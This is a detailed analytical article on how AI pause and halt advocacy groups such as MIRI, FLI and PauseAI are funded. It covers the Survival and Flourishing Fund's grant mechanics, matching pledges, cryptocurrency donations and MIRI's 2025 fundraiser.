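Anna goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Ben then gives to the protest group, because he rates its first step at 0.9 and the lab's second at 0.4. On her second turn, Anna gives to the lab again, because she rates its second step at 0.8 and the protest group's at 0. Ben gives to the protest group again, because he rates its second step at 0.7 and the lab's third at 0.2. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

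A committee that needed a majority would have given the protest group nothing, since Anna would vote against it and a tie is not a majority. Averaging the two sets of figures would have given the lab $300,000 and the protest group $100,000, because the four steps with the highest averages include all three of the lab's (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) but only the first of the protest group's (0.5, 0.35 and 0.15).

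Similarly, with twelve recommenders, a group that eleven of them think is useless will still get money if the twelfth has a budget and likes it better than everything else. Mowshowitz advises applicants that "what mostly matters is finding a champion". The size of the grant also depends on the champion's budget. If Tallinn trusted Anna more and gave her $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the protest group's grant would halve.

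MIRI's 2025 award resembles the case of Ben's protest group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom Track recommenders and only $46,000 from the six on the Main Track. A simulated recommender in the same round, which used the average of everybody's curves, directed $3.58 million in total, including $676,000 to the research group FAR AI but nothing to MIRI.

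Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were both on the Main Track. Recommenders with a conflict of interest normally stay out of the decision, so the Main Track's small figure for MIRI may be weak evidence of what its members thought of the organization. Tallinn's own choices also mattered a great deal. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million. With the planned budget, its three members could hardly have given MIRI so much without neglecting nearly everyone else.

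### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group about to run out of money. SFF therefore lets about forty people, called speculators, approve quick advances known as speculation grants. A speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. In early 2025 the speculators had around $20 million between them, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). Speculators who have let SFF publish their names include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares.

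SFF deducts the advance from whatever the main round later recommends. A group that gets $50,000 early and a recommendation of $80,000 receives another $30,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, the group keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. In 2025 the Secure AI Project got an advance of $520,000 from speculators and a later recommendation of $383,000, so it received $137,000 more than the main round recommended.

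Speculation grants are also the usual way into the main round. In 2024, an applicant needed at least $10,000 from speculators to be guaranteed consideration, though a recommender could bring in others. In its guidance for the 2026 round, SFF said that over 95 percent of evaluated applications had a speculation grant.

Each grant comes out of the speculator's budget, which SFF later refills, by more if the main round's recommenders think the grant was a good one. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant that the recommenders rate well, and ends up with $249,000 to give away. A speculator who backs a protest group that the recommenders dislike will have less to give next time. This gives speculators a reason to make conventional grants, although an applicant needs only one of the forty speculators to take the risk.

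### What a matching pledge changes

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching grant, which SFF calls a matching pledge. The applicant chooses the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, and one of several deadlines. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the software favours applicants who opt in, because each of Tallinn's dollars should then also bring in outside money.

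The software measures this advantage by comparing the value of a grant with and without the outside money. Suppose Ben's protest group was set to receive $100,000, which by his figures is worth 90,000 units of good. If the group takes the money as a one-for-one match and raises the full amount, it has $200,000, worth 90,000 + 70,000 = 160,000 units. The software divides 160,000 by 90,000 and multiplies the group's curve by the result, about 1.8. In practice the multiplier would be lower, because the software allows for the chance that the group won't claim the whole pledge.

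So a match does not mean that SFF especially favours a group. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor's account of their choices, at first treated the list of matches as a guide to which groups SFF most wanted others to support. A commenter who worked for one of those groups pointed out that the list shows only which groups had asked for a match, and the donor corrected the post.

For a donor, the value of a match depends on what everyone else gives before the deadline. Call the donor's gift *g*, the total from other donors *D* and the cap on the match *C*. With a one-for-one match, the gift increases the group's income by:

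*g* + min(*D* + *g*, *C*) − min(*D*, *C*)

With a matching cap of $1.6 million, about the size of MIRI's, a $10,000 gift adds $20,000 to MIRI's total if other donors give $1 million. If they give $1,595,000, only half of the gift fits under the cap, so it adds $15,000. If they give $2 million, it adds $10,000, the same as without a match. This is true even for someone who gave on the first day, because later donors would have claimed the whole match anyway. An appeal to "double your donation" is therefore accurate only if the fundraiser ends below the cap.

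Tallinn's matching pledges through SFF depend more on other people's gifts than many matches do. Charity Navigator reports that 55 percent of nonprofit professionals don't believe advertised matches depend on those gifts at all. SFF asks for copies of donation receipts before it pays, and groups that raise too little lose the rest of the pledge. But it also counts gifts that donors had already planned and gifts from people who had never heard of the match, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. A group with enough loyal donors could therefore collect the full amount without persuading anyone to give more, much as it would collect an ordinary grant.

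Tallinn keeps any matching money that a group fails to claim and can give it to something else, perhaps in the next round. A donor who unlocks $10,000 for MIRI has therefore probably moved it from another of Tallinn's causes. The match makes a donation more valuable if the donor thinks a halt campaign is worth much more than the average SFF grant, but not if they think the two are about equally good.

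### What the halt groups received

MIRI is the only one of the main halt and pause groups on SFF's 2025 list. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, which was 4.7 percent of the $34.33 million it recommended in total. Only two applicants got more. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, got $2,035,000, and the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI, got $1,635,000.

The list shows MIRI's entire award as a speculation grant (an advance) of $215,000 and a matching pledge of $1,392,000. MIRI told its donors that the match was worth $1.6 million, which is roughly the sum of the two. The most likely explanation is that the speculation grant was also conditional on matching, as $880,000 of the round's speculation grants were. MIRI also handles half of a $593,000 award to the Eisenstat Research Program, but that money is for research and should not count as campaign funding.

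PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI do not appear on SFF's list of awards, though SFF says the list covers "most" of them, so a small one could be missing. Lobbying did not rule a group out, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research charity, received $772,000. Encode AI, which later gave organisational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, received $516,000. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the round's funding for AI work of all kinds at about $29 million, of which the halt groups received about 5.5 percent.

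The amounts that halt groups received in earlier years are less clear. SFF's two rounds in 2023 distributed $21 million and $21.29 million, though the second figure includes $9.62 million from a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants. In 2024 the general round distributed $19.86 million and a round for chip security technology distributed another $4.1 million, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has named SFF among her funders, but the group posted an appeal headed "SFF main round did us dirty!" on the crowdfunding site Manifund after its application to the 2024 main round failed.

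The announced rounds don't include all of SFF's grants, either. SFF's total for 2024 was $41 million, about $17 million more than those two rounds. Some of the difference probably went through speculation grants and a committee that SFF set up that year to make grants without waiting for applications. A group missing from a round's list may therefore still have received some of Tallinn's money.

Mowshowitz's account of the 2024 round suggests one reason why a process that rewards champions funded MIRI and passed over PauseAI US. He had well over 100 applications to judge and time to look closely at only a few, so he relied heavily on people he trusted to vouch for a project. He admits that this favours insiders. MIRI dates from 2000 and its leaders serve as recommenders and speculators, while PauseAI US was new and probably few of the recommenders knew its work at first hand. An unusual group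 can do well in the S-process, but it helps a lot if the recommenders already know it.

That wasn't enough to get MIRI a large grant from Mowshowitz in 2024. He was confident that its staff deserved support for whatever they thought best to do or advocate, but MIRI needed more than his whole budget, and he preferred to save his money for groups that other donors would find harder to understand. He was on the Freedom Track again in 2025, when almost all of MIRI's award came from that track. SFF does not publish the amounts by individual, so it is unclear whether he was MIRI's champion.

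### The 2026 round

SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* set aside $14 million to $28 million of this for the main round and the rest for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which would not fund a halt campaign. SFF's estimates tend to be low. The 2025 round distributed well over its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and the 2023 and 2024 totals were at or above the top of the expected range.

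Applicants faced more competition, with about 200 proposals compared with 120 the year before. SFF had also become more wary of funding campaigns. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critical post by one of that year's recommenders, describes confusing new eligibility policies, some of which were meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large fraction of the money. A limit like that would hurt halt groups more than a sceptical majority of recommenders does, because one strongly supportive recommender can get a group funded despite the others' doubts, but not if the rules exclude it. SFF's operator replied to many of the post's complaints and corrected several facts about the workload and the software, but did not dispute the complaint about eligibility.

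SFF planned to announce the main results in September 2026. It is not yet clear how much of the money went to halt groups or how strictly SFF applied the policy. Speculators had already approved more than $8 million in April and May.

The post's author hoped that SFF's funders would move to a rival system from Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process. That system, Lightcone Commons, has since completed its first round. It is open to any funder, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. Its evaluators can recommend groups that have not applied. The system would appeal to a halt campaign because a champion could reach several donors at once instead of only Tallinn.

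### Tallinn's views and his investments

Tallinn is closer to the campaigns than Moskovitz was in 2025. He co-founded FLI and signed its pause letter. But he also helped finance two of the companies the campaigns want to stop. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

He has said he makes such investments mainly to have a voice on safety in companies that would be built with or without him. That argument is reasonable if other investors would have supplied the same money and cared less about the danger. It is weaker for Anthropic's first round than for later ones, because a new company has fewer investors to choose from and early money does more to get it started. It is also hard to identify a decision at either company that he changed.

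A worldwide halt would cost Tallinn a good deal, although his fortune also includes large cryptocurrency holdings. He signed the pause letter anyway, and much of MIRI's 2025 award depended on how much money he chose to allocate to the Freedom Track. Moskovitz and Tallinn both had stakes in Anthropic, but for years only Tallinn funded halt campaigns, so a stake in the company can't by itself explain why a donor would refuse. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge about Coefficient Giving.

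## How cryptocurrency fortunes came to pay for halt advocacy

By 2020, Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, as Kahn reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020). Several other people whose money paid for halt campaigns also held large amounts of it. Their biggest gifts reached FLI and MIRI in 2021, before FLI called for a pause or MIRI asked governments for a halt.

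### Where the fortunes came from

Vitalik Buterin's wealth comes from Ethereum, whose coin is called Ether, but his gift to FLI came from another coin, Shiba Inu. According to Fortune (2021), someone using the name Ryoshi created this "meme coin", which began as a joke, in August 2020 and claimed to have given Buterin half of all the coins. Buterin has since said that the developers sent him the coins as a marketing tactic, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*. He had not asked or paid for them.

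MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donor is anonymous, so outsiders can't check MIRI's description of this person as a cryptocurrency investor and long-time supporter. Greg Colbourn, a British donor to PauseAI, was an early cryptocurrency investor and founded a hotel in Blackpool for people working on effective altruist projects. The size of his fortune isn't public.

Tallinn's fortune comes only partly from cryptocurrency. He used money from Skype to invest in other companies and in cryptocurrency, and he has invested in Anthropic since Kahn wrote about him. Cryptocurrency may now be a much smaller part of his wealth.

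### Why donors give the tokens themselves

Donors usually owe tax on the gain when they sell an asset that has risen in value, but usually not when they give the asset to a charity. An American charity can then sell it without paying the tax either. Tallinn gave Faculty, a London AI company, 350 Ether (about $434,000) in January 2018 and 50 Bitcoins (about $316,000) in March 2020. He told Kahn that he gave the coins directly because converting them to cash first would have created an unnecessary tax bill and left him with less to give.

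The tax saving can be large, but the market price of a token can greatly overstate what anyone will get for it. The price comes from the most recent trades, which may have been small. A large sale uses up the highest bids and pushes the price down.

Suppose Dana, a wealthy American, paid $50,000 for a million tokens several years ago, and they now trade at $1 each. Their market value is $1 million. Many small tokens trade through an automated pool, which holds both tokens and dollars and sets the price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay constant. Call the tokens in the pool *T*, the dollars *D* and the number of tokens for sale *q*. Ignoring fees, the seller receives:

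*D* × *q* / (*T* + *q*)

If the pool holds 4 million tokens and $4 million, selling Dana's million tokens at once raises $4,000,000 × 1,000,000 / 5,000,000 = $800,000, and the price falls from $1 to 64 cents. If Dana had owned 4 million tokens, as many as the pool holds, selling them all at once would have raised only $2 million, half their market value. Selling slowly gives new buyers time to arrive, but the price may collapse in the meantime.

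If Dana sells the tokens and gives away the proceeds, her gain is $750,000. At the top federal rate on long-term gains, 23.8 percent, she pays $178,500 in tax and the charity gets $621,500. If she gives the tokens directly, the charity sells them and keeps the full $800,000. Dana can also usually deduct their fair market value from her taxable income, within annual limits. That value may be well above what the charity gets from selling them, so the public can subsidise money the charity never receives.

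The charity could spend the $800,000 at once or invest it as an endowment. If it spends 4 percent a year, it has $32,000 for the first year and may be able to continue indefinitely. To turn tokens into an endowment, a charity therefore has to sell them for something less volatile and spend slowly.

### What FLI got for its Shiba Inu

In May 2021 Buterin gave Shiba Inu coins with a market value of about $1 billion to a fund for Covid relief in India. Fortune questioned how much of that the fund could convert into supplies such as oxygen. FLI, which received another large share of his coins, faced the same problem.

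FLI's income in 2020 was $482,479, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its tax filings. The next year FLI recorded non-cash gifts of $665,882,523, according to the nonprofit-data site Intellispect. That was nearly 1,400 times its total income in 2020, and almost all of it must have been Buterin's tokens.

FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, about 19 percent of the value it had recorded for the gifts. Some of the loss may have come from FLI's own selling and some from a general fall in the price. FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. By the end of that year it held only $28,400 in digital assets.

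The filings combine the tokens with FLI's other investments, so they allow only a rough estimate of what the sale raised. If FLI lost nothing on the tokens after 2021, they brought in about $542 million ($665.9 million minus $123.6 million). If all of the 2022 loss came from the tokens, the total was about $391 million. Buterin's figure, roughly $500 million, falls within this range. He hadn't expected the gift to yield so much, according to Particle.news.

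### From endowment to campaign

FLI moved most of the money out of its own accounts in 2022, when it granted $372.7 million to other organisations. Kindora's list of FLI's grants, *Future of Life Institute*, shows $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation (separate from Lightcone Commons) and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora wrongly dates both transfers to 2025. The Lightcone Foundation's first tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, records the $162.6 million in 2022, and Cause IQ says the Future of Life Foundation began that year. The two transfers make up about half of FLI's 2022 grants, and Kindora's list does not show where most of the other half went.

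The Lightcone Foundation works as an endowment for FLI. Its four board members in 2022, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board. At the end of that year it had $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in publicly traded securities. Buterin's meme coins had become a fairly ordinary investment portfolio, so FLI's later campaigns did not depend on the price of Shiba Inu.

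The Lightcone Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45.2 million in 2025, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*. One donor provided 99 percent of FLI's income that year, and the size of the grant shows that it was Lightcone. At that rate, the money the foundation held at the end of 2022 would last little more than three years without investment gains or new money. FLI has since added at least $6.5 million to the foundation, and its investments may have grown, but it is spending much faster than a permanent endowment could sustain.

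The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Cryptocurrency money reached a protest group through FLI's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, which FLI published in *PauseAI US* (2026). The grant is equal to less than 1 percent of what FLI gave away in 2025. Buterin's gift has probably done far more for halt advocacy through FLI's own campaigning, such as the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement.

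Much of FLI's spending has nothing to do with a halt. Kindora lists $1.1 million for a project to conserve biodiversity and nearly $620,000 for research into the consequences of nuclear war. One grant of about $2.5 million supported several projects, including Encode AI.

Some of the money is also hard to trace. FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021. The Lightcone Foundation gave the same organization another $10 million in 2022, through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later. Outsiders can see contributions to these funds but often can't tell which grants a particular account made.

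### MIRI's windfall of May 2021

MIRI announced two large cryptocurrency gifts in the same month as Buterin's donation to India. Its anonymous supporter gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that let holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, a lending system built on Ethereum. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, making the gift the largest it had received up to then. Buterin gave 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159 at the time.

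Together the gifts were worth about $20 million, probably more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in all its grants from 2016 to 2020. MIRI sold the MKR soon after receiving it, which fixed its value in dollars. Keeping cryptocurrency would have been risky. Ether fell below $1,000 in June 2022, when Buterin's gift of 1,050 Ether would have sold for only about a quarter of its value on the day he gave it.

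The anonymous donor also limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the money a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. By then MIRI was campaigning for a halt, and $5.6 million was more than three-quarters of what it spent that year. The donor had given the money to an organisation known for technical research, but because of the schedule, a good part of it remained when MIRI changed its purpose.

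### How giving follows the market

People give more when they feel rich, and cryptocurrency owners can suddenly feel rich when prices boom. The anonymous donor had previously given MIRI about $1 million in Ether in 2017, another boom year, and Buterin also gave to MIRI that year.

Tallinn explicitly tied his giving to cryptocurrency by pledging to fund grants each year from 2021 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of Ether. That price was about $1,190 in 2023 and $2,100 in 2024, so his minimum rose from $23.8 million to $42 million. By his own account, he funded about $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, through SFF and other channels. His giving rose much less steeply than the minimum, which suggests that he partly shielded his grantees from changes in Ether's price.

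The evidence from MIRI's 2025 fundraiser is weaker. MIRI suggests that falling cryptocurrency prices in the last quarter of that year may have reduced gifts from crypto-linked donors, who had given a lot in earlier booms. But MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years and had changed its strategy in that time, so some former donors may have lost touch or disliked the new direction. The fundraiser still raised more than any of MIRI's previous ones.

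The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 did much more damage to AI safety funding in general. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, which began making large grants for AI safety and related causes that year. When FTX failed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments.

The halt campaigns escaped most of the direct damage from FTX's collapse. PauseAI and ControlAI did not exist in their present form until 2023. FLI received only $21,898 in donations in 2022, according to ProPublica, so it can't have received a large FTX grant that year. MIRI still had money from its 2021 gifts. The indirect damage is harder to measure, but groups that had lost FTX money turned to the remaining donors, including Tallinn, just as the new campaigns were looking for their first grants.

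### Was cryptocurrency money more willing to back a halt?

Buterin is FLI's largest donor by far, but he now says he is no longer closely aligned with it, which makes it hard to argue that cryptocurrency donors were simply braver than foundations. He objects that FLI moved from a research-focused plan to cultural and political advocacy, and warns that large, well-funded lobbying can have fragile or authoritarian results, including pressure to ban open-source AI. FLI could make that move without his approval because his gift was unconditional. He has no formal or informal role in its decisions, according to FLI's *Finances*.

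In a January 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and called for defensive technology, liability rules and regulation, according to Bitcoinist. If liability proved too weak, he favoured building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. But he distrusts plans that concentrate power. In December 2026 he criticised one in which safety-minded companies would take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He argued instead for stronger defences and broader access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

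A tolerance for unpopular causes therefore can't explain the biggest gift. That explanation fits Colbourn much better, since he has publicly called for a global moratorium on advanced AI and knew PauseAI's aims when he gave to it. The anonymous donor's reasons are unknown.

These gifts were easier to make because few people had to approve them. Buterin's donation surprised MIRI, and no committee had to agree that FLI could use hundreds of millions of dollars well. Foundation staff usually size a grant to the applicant's budget, and it is hard to imagine them recommending one close to 1,400 times an organisation's annual income. Having few decision-makers explains the speed and size of the gifts better than their purpose. Buterin gave 13,292 Ether to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly supports global health, which was more than twelve times what he gave MIRI. Moskovitz could also have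 given to a halt campaign without his staff's approval, as he did in 2026.

Early contact with MIRI's ideas is a better-supported explanation, at least for Tallinn. He has usually traced his worries about AI to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, which he read in 2009, though Kahn traces them to Tallinn's investment in DeepMind. Tallinn supported MIRI long before it turned to advocacy and continued to do so afterwards. But many people at Open Philanthropy knew the same arguments, and Luke Muehlhauser had run MIRI before he joined. Knowing MIRI's ideas early may have made a donor more likely to support a halt campaign, but it was not enough by itself.

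The form of the gifts explains more than any of these. Open Philanthropy also supported FLI and MIRI while they were mainly research organisations and research funders, but through limited grants that it could decline to renew. Buterin gave FLI enough money to last for years and could not withdraw it. MIRI's anonymous donor spread one gift over five years. When the two organisations began to campaign for a pause or a halt, they still had this money and did not need to ask the donors again. Tallinn and Colbourn chose to fund halt campaigns, but most of the cryptocurrency money came from gifts made before the campaigns began.

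## MIRI's money before and after its turn to treaty advocacy

MIRI paid for the first years of its halt campaign from reserves and held its first fundraiser for that work in December 2025. A few weeks after the fundraiser closed, two donors gave almost four times its total, which included matching funds.

### Two changes of purpose

MIRI's original aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. According to its 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. That plan led them to the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment became MIRI's main subject for most of two decades.

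MIRI gave up on this approach gradually. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving into communications and governance research in 2023, according to an end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). By then it thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to "hit the brakes" for a very long time.

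In 2024 MIRI also dropped its agent foundations team, which worked on the theory of goal-directed systems. One reader of the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the team, the reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in a separate organisation, where they could raise their own money and would not depend on managers who had little hope for their work. Another reader, responding to the strategy update from MIRI (2024), asked how confident a research group could be of making a difference in policy.

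The work that MIRI still called research had also changed. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, describes the research programme as technical analysis to support AI governance. All three papers it gives as examples are about governance, including one on how to verify international agreements about AI development.

### Living on old gifts

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of MIRI's tax filings. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

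| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million. It received $3.4 million in contributions and $1.9 million from investments and other sources. The remaining $13.4 million came from reserves, which MIRI had built up mainly from the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021.

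Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI in the years before, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits it with $15,925,143 in all. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives a lower figure, just over $14.7 million by July 2022. MIRI's list includes any matching money that a donor's gifts brought in, which may explain some of the difference. Only one donor seems to have given more by July 2022, the anonymous cryptocurrency investor whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists first among its largest contributors.

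MIRI pooled most of its money, so nobody can say which donors paid for the draft treaty or the book. But Open Philanthropy's grants covered much of its research costs up to about 2021, and without them MIRI would have started its campaign with smaller reserves. Open Philanthropy therefore probably helped pay for some halt advocacy without choosing to.

Donors gave MIRI $595,907 in 2024, less than in any other year since at least 2010. MIRI's investments earned one and a half times as much. MIRI had hardly asked donors for money, so the low total isn't good evidence that they disliked the new strategy. It spent $22,430 on fundraising that year and had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, when it sought $1 million to hire more alignment researchers.

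MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it. Most of its reserves were in a broad mix of stocks and bonds, and markets had done well. It expected to end the year with about $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it normally tries to hold at least that much. In its end-of-year update, MIRI told supporters that it did not urgently need money but would welcome some as a sign of what it could raise later. It did not know how many funders of its alignment research would also pay for advocacy. Raising money might become easier, because the new message was simpler and the public had become more interested in the danger from AI. If it became harder, MIRI would have to scale back drastically.

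### The fundraiser of December 2025

A year later, MIRI could no longer postpone the question. It expected to have $10 million left at the end of December. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so two years of reserves would require $16 million. MIRI set a fundraising target of $6 million to cover the difference. Individual donors would need to give $4.4 million, and SFF's match would supply the rest. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more experiments.

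The campaign started badly. At one point in December the public counter showed $547,024, half of which was matching money. A supporter who had just given about $1,000 calculated that at this pace individuals would give only about $368,000 by the deadline, and called the situation "borderline catastrophic" because MIRI stood to lose at least $1.2 million of the match. Somebody else wondered whether MIRI was promoting the appeal so little because other funders were ready to step in. A part-time SFF employee warned that a poor response could also make SFF less enthusiastic about funding MIRI in future.

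The forecast was far too low, because it assumed that people would give at an even rate. Many donors wait until the last days of December, when the American tax year ends. According to the recap that MIRI published in 2026, individuals gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December alone. Their total came to $1,802,437. With the full match, the fundraiser brought in $3,402,437. (The recap also prints the total as $3,409,437, which is a slip, since the two parts don't add up to it.)

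MIRI came closer to missing part of the match than the final total suggests. By its final count, individuals had given $1,220,010 by the end of 30 December, about $380,000 short of what MIRI needed to collect all of SFF's money. In January the count stood at just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match. MIRI later added cheques that donors had posted in time, contributions from employers and some other late arrivals. These put the total about $202,000 above the cap on the match, so losing any one gift smaller than that would not have reduced the matching money.

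The fundraiser set a record for MIRI but reached only 57 percent of its target. That percentage includes SFF's share, which had been promised in advance. Individuals gave only 41 percent of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for.

About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before provided 62 percent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors provided 38 percent, about $3,500 each. The real averages are probably a little lower, because MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person. About fifty individuals gave roughly $5,000 or more.

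Enough of MIRI's old supporters stayed to provide most of the money, which partly answers its question about them. The campaign also attracted many people who had never funded its research. But $1.8 million would cover less than a quarter of the 2026 budget, so donors like these couldn't fund MIRI on their own at its present size, even if they gave as much as in their best year.

### What supporters asked to see

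One reader of MIRI's 2024 update complained that it contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team admitted that the update was short on detail. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, setting up new teams and starting long projects. The staff member thought donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

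The proper appeal did include a budget, which divided 2026 spending into $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations, and showed how much of each would be spent on people. But when MIRI posted the appeal online, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. MIRI had kept much of its earlier research private for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. The reader suggested MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on the secret projects, what kind of work they involved and whether they had produced anything.

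A MIRI employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the lists were missing because MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one at length. Secrecy wasn't the reason, the employee said. MIRI was looking for donors who were happy with that approach, the employee wrote, and people who would rather buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

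The reader was not satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, which had failed and what each had cost. The reader pointed out that many other charities change their plans often and still answer such questions when they want money from donors who care about effectiveness. The employee named two clear successes, the agent foundations research and the book, and said a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also said that MIRI usually decided whether a project was worth doing and then looked for the money, rather than dividing up a fixed budget. The employee could not offer a way to judge future projects from past ones, since MIRI meant to try things it had never tried.

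This answer is frank, and it is reasonable for speculative research, where most attempts fail and a few matter a great deal. It is less convincing for advocacy. MIRI could list the officials it briefs, the proposals they take up and changes in public opinion, even if it couldn't prove that it had caused them. In its appeal, MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable influence on their thinking, but it didn't name them. It also described media attention at length while acknowledging that attention was not the goal. In 2026 MIRI hoped to hire, among others, someone to measure which arguments and types of communication work, which suggests that it knew this was a weakness.

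Another critic objected to MIRI's request for $6 million to $10 million, arguing that the money might otherwise go to very poor people, farm animals or other AI safety groups. For that reason, and because MIRI wanted to use the money to influence national and international policy, the critic said its leaders' record of predictions and handling of criticism deserved close scrutiny. The employee disputed much of this, but agreed that MIRI was not entitled to anyone's money.

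### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI missed its target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor approached it and offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million. That is close to the shortfall of just under $2.8 million in the January count. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

The fundraiser brought the total to about $16.3 million. Two people gave nearly four-fifths of that, with Moskovitz providing 61 percent and the anonymous donor 18 percent. The roughly 350 people who gave in December provided 11 percent, and SFF provided 10 percent.

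The next table shows how long MIRI could have operated from the start of 2026 on its expected reserve of $10 million, with no further income. It covers spending of $8 million a year, which was MIRI's median budget, and $10 million a year, which was near the top of its projections.

| Money available | Total | Years at $8 million | Years at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves only | $10.0 million | 1.3 | 1.0 |
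| With the December donations and match | $13.4 million | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| With the anonymous gift | $16.3 million | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With Moskovitz's gift | $26.3 million | 3.3 | 2.6 |

MIRI says this roughly tripled its reserves. By these figures, the reserves grew to about 2.6 times their previous size, so MIRI either rounded up or finished 2025 with less than it had expected.

The anonymous gift had already brought MIRI to its goal of two years' reserves at the median budget, so Moskovitz's money let MIRI grow faster or last longer rather than saving it from closure. It could now spend about $13 million a year, nearly twice the $7.1 million it spent in 2025, and still have two years of money. MIRI says the gifts made it much more confident about hiring and ambitious plans. They also freed its leaders from months of fundraising, which matters because MIRI is small and its chief executive and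 president do much of the talking to policymakers themselves.

Whether MIRI should hold on to so much money is debatable. It told donors that the next few years might be especially important, which is a reason to spend quickly. But people with policy experience are unlikely to leave a secure job for one that might disappear within a year, and MIRI had just seen how little it could count on from small donors. If those donors gave $1.8 million every year and nobody else gave anything, MIRI could spend $8 million a year until early 2030, or $10 million a year until early 2029. After that it would need another very large gift or have to shrink.

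Counting the $10 million and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has probably supplied around $25 million of MIRI's income since 2016, which would make it the largest source of money in MIRI's history. The support lapsed around the time that MIRI was losing faith in technical research, and resumed after MIRI had spent about two years openly asking governments for a halt.

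### What the money buys

MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, including $4.9 million on salaries and benefits. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, which was about 9 percent of that year's spending and slightly more than MIRI received in contributions. MIRI had paid another employee, Edward Kmett, that much in 2021, but donors who give a few thousand dollars might reasonably want to know about Yudkowsky's salary. A critic brought it up during the fundraiser.

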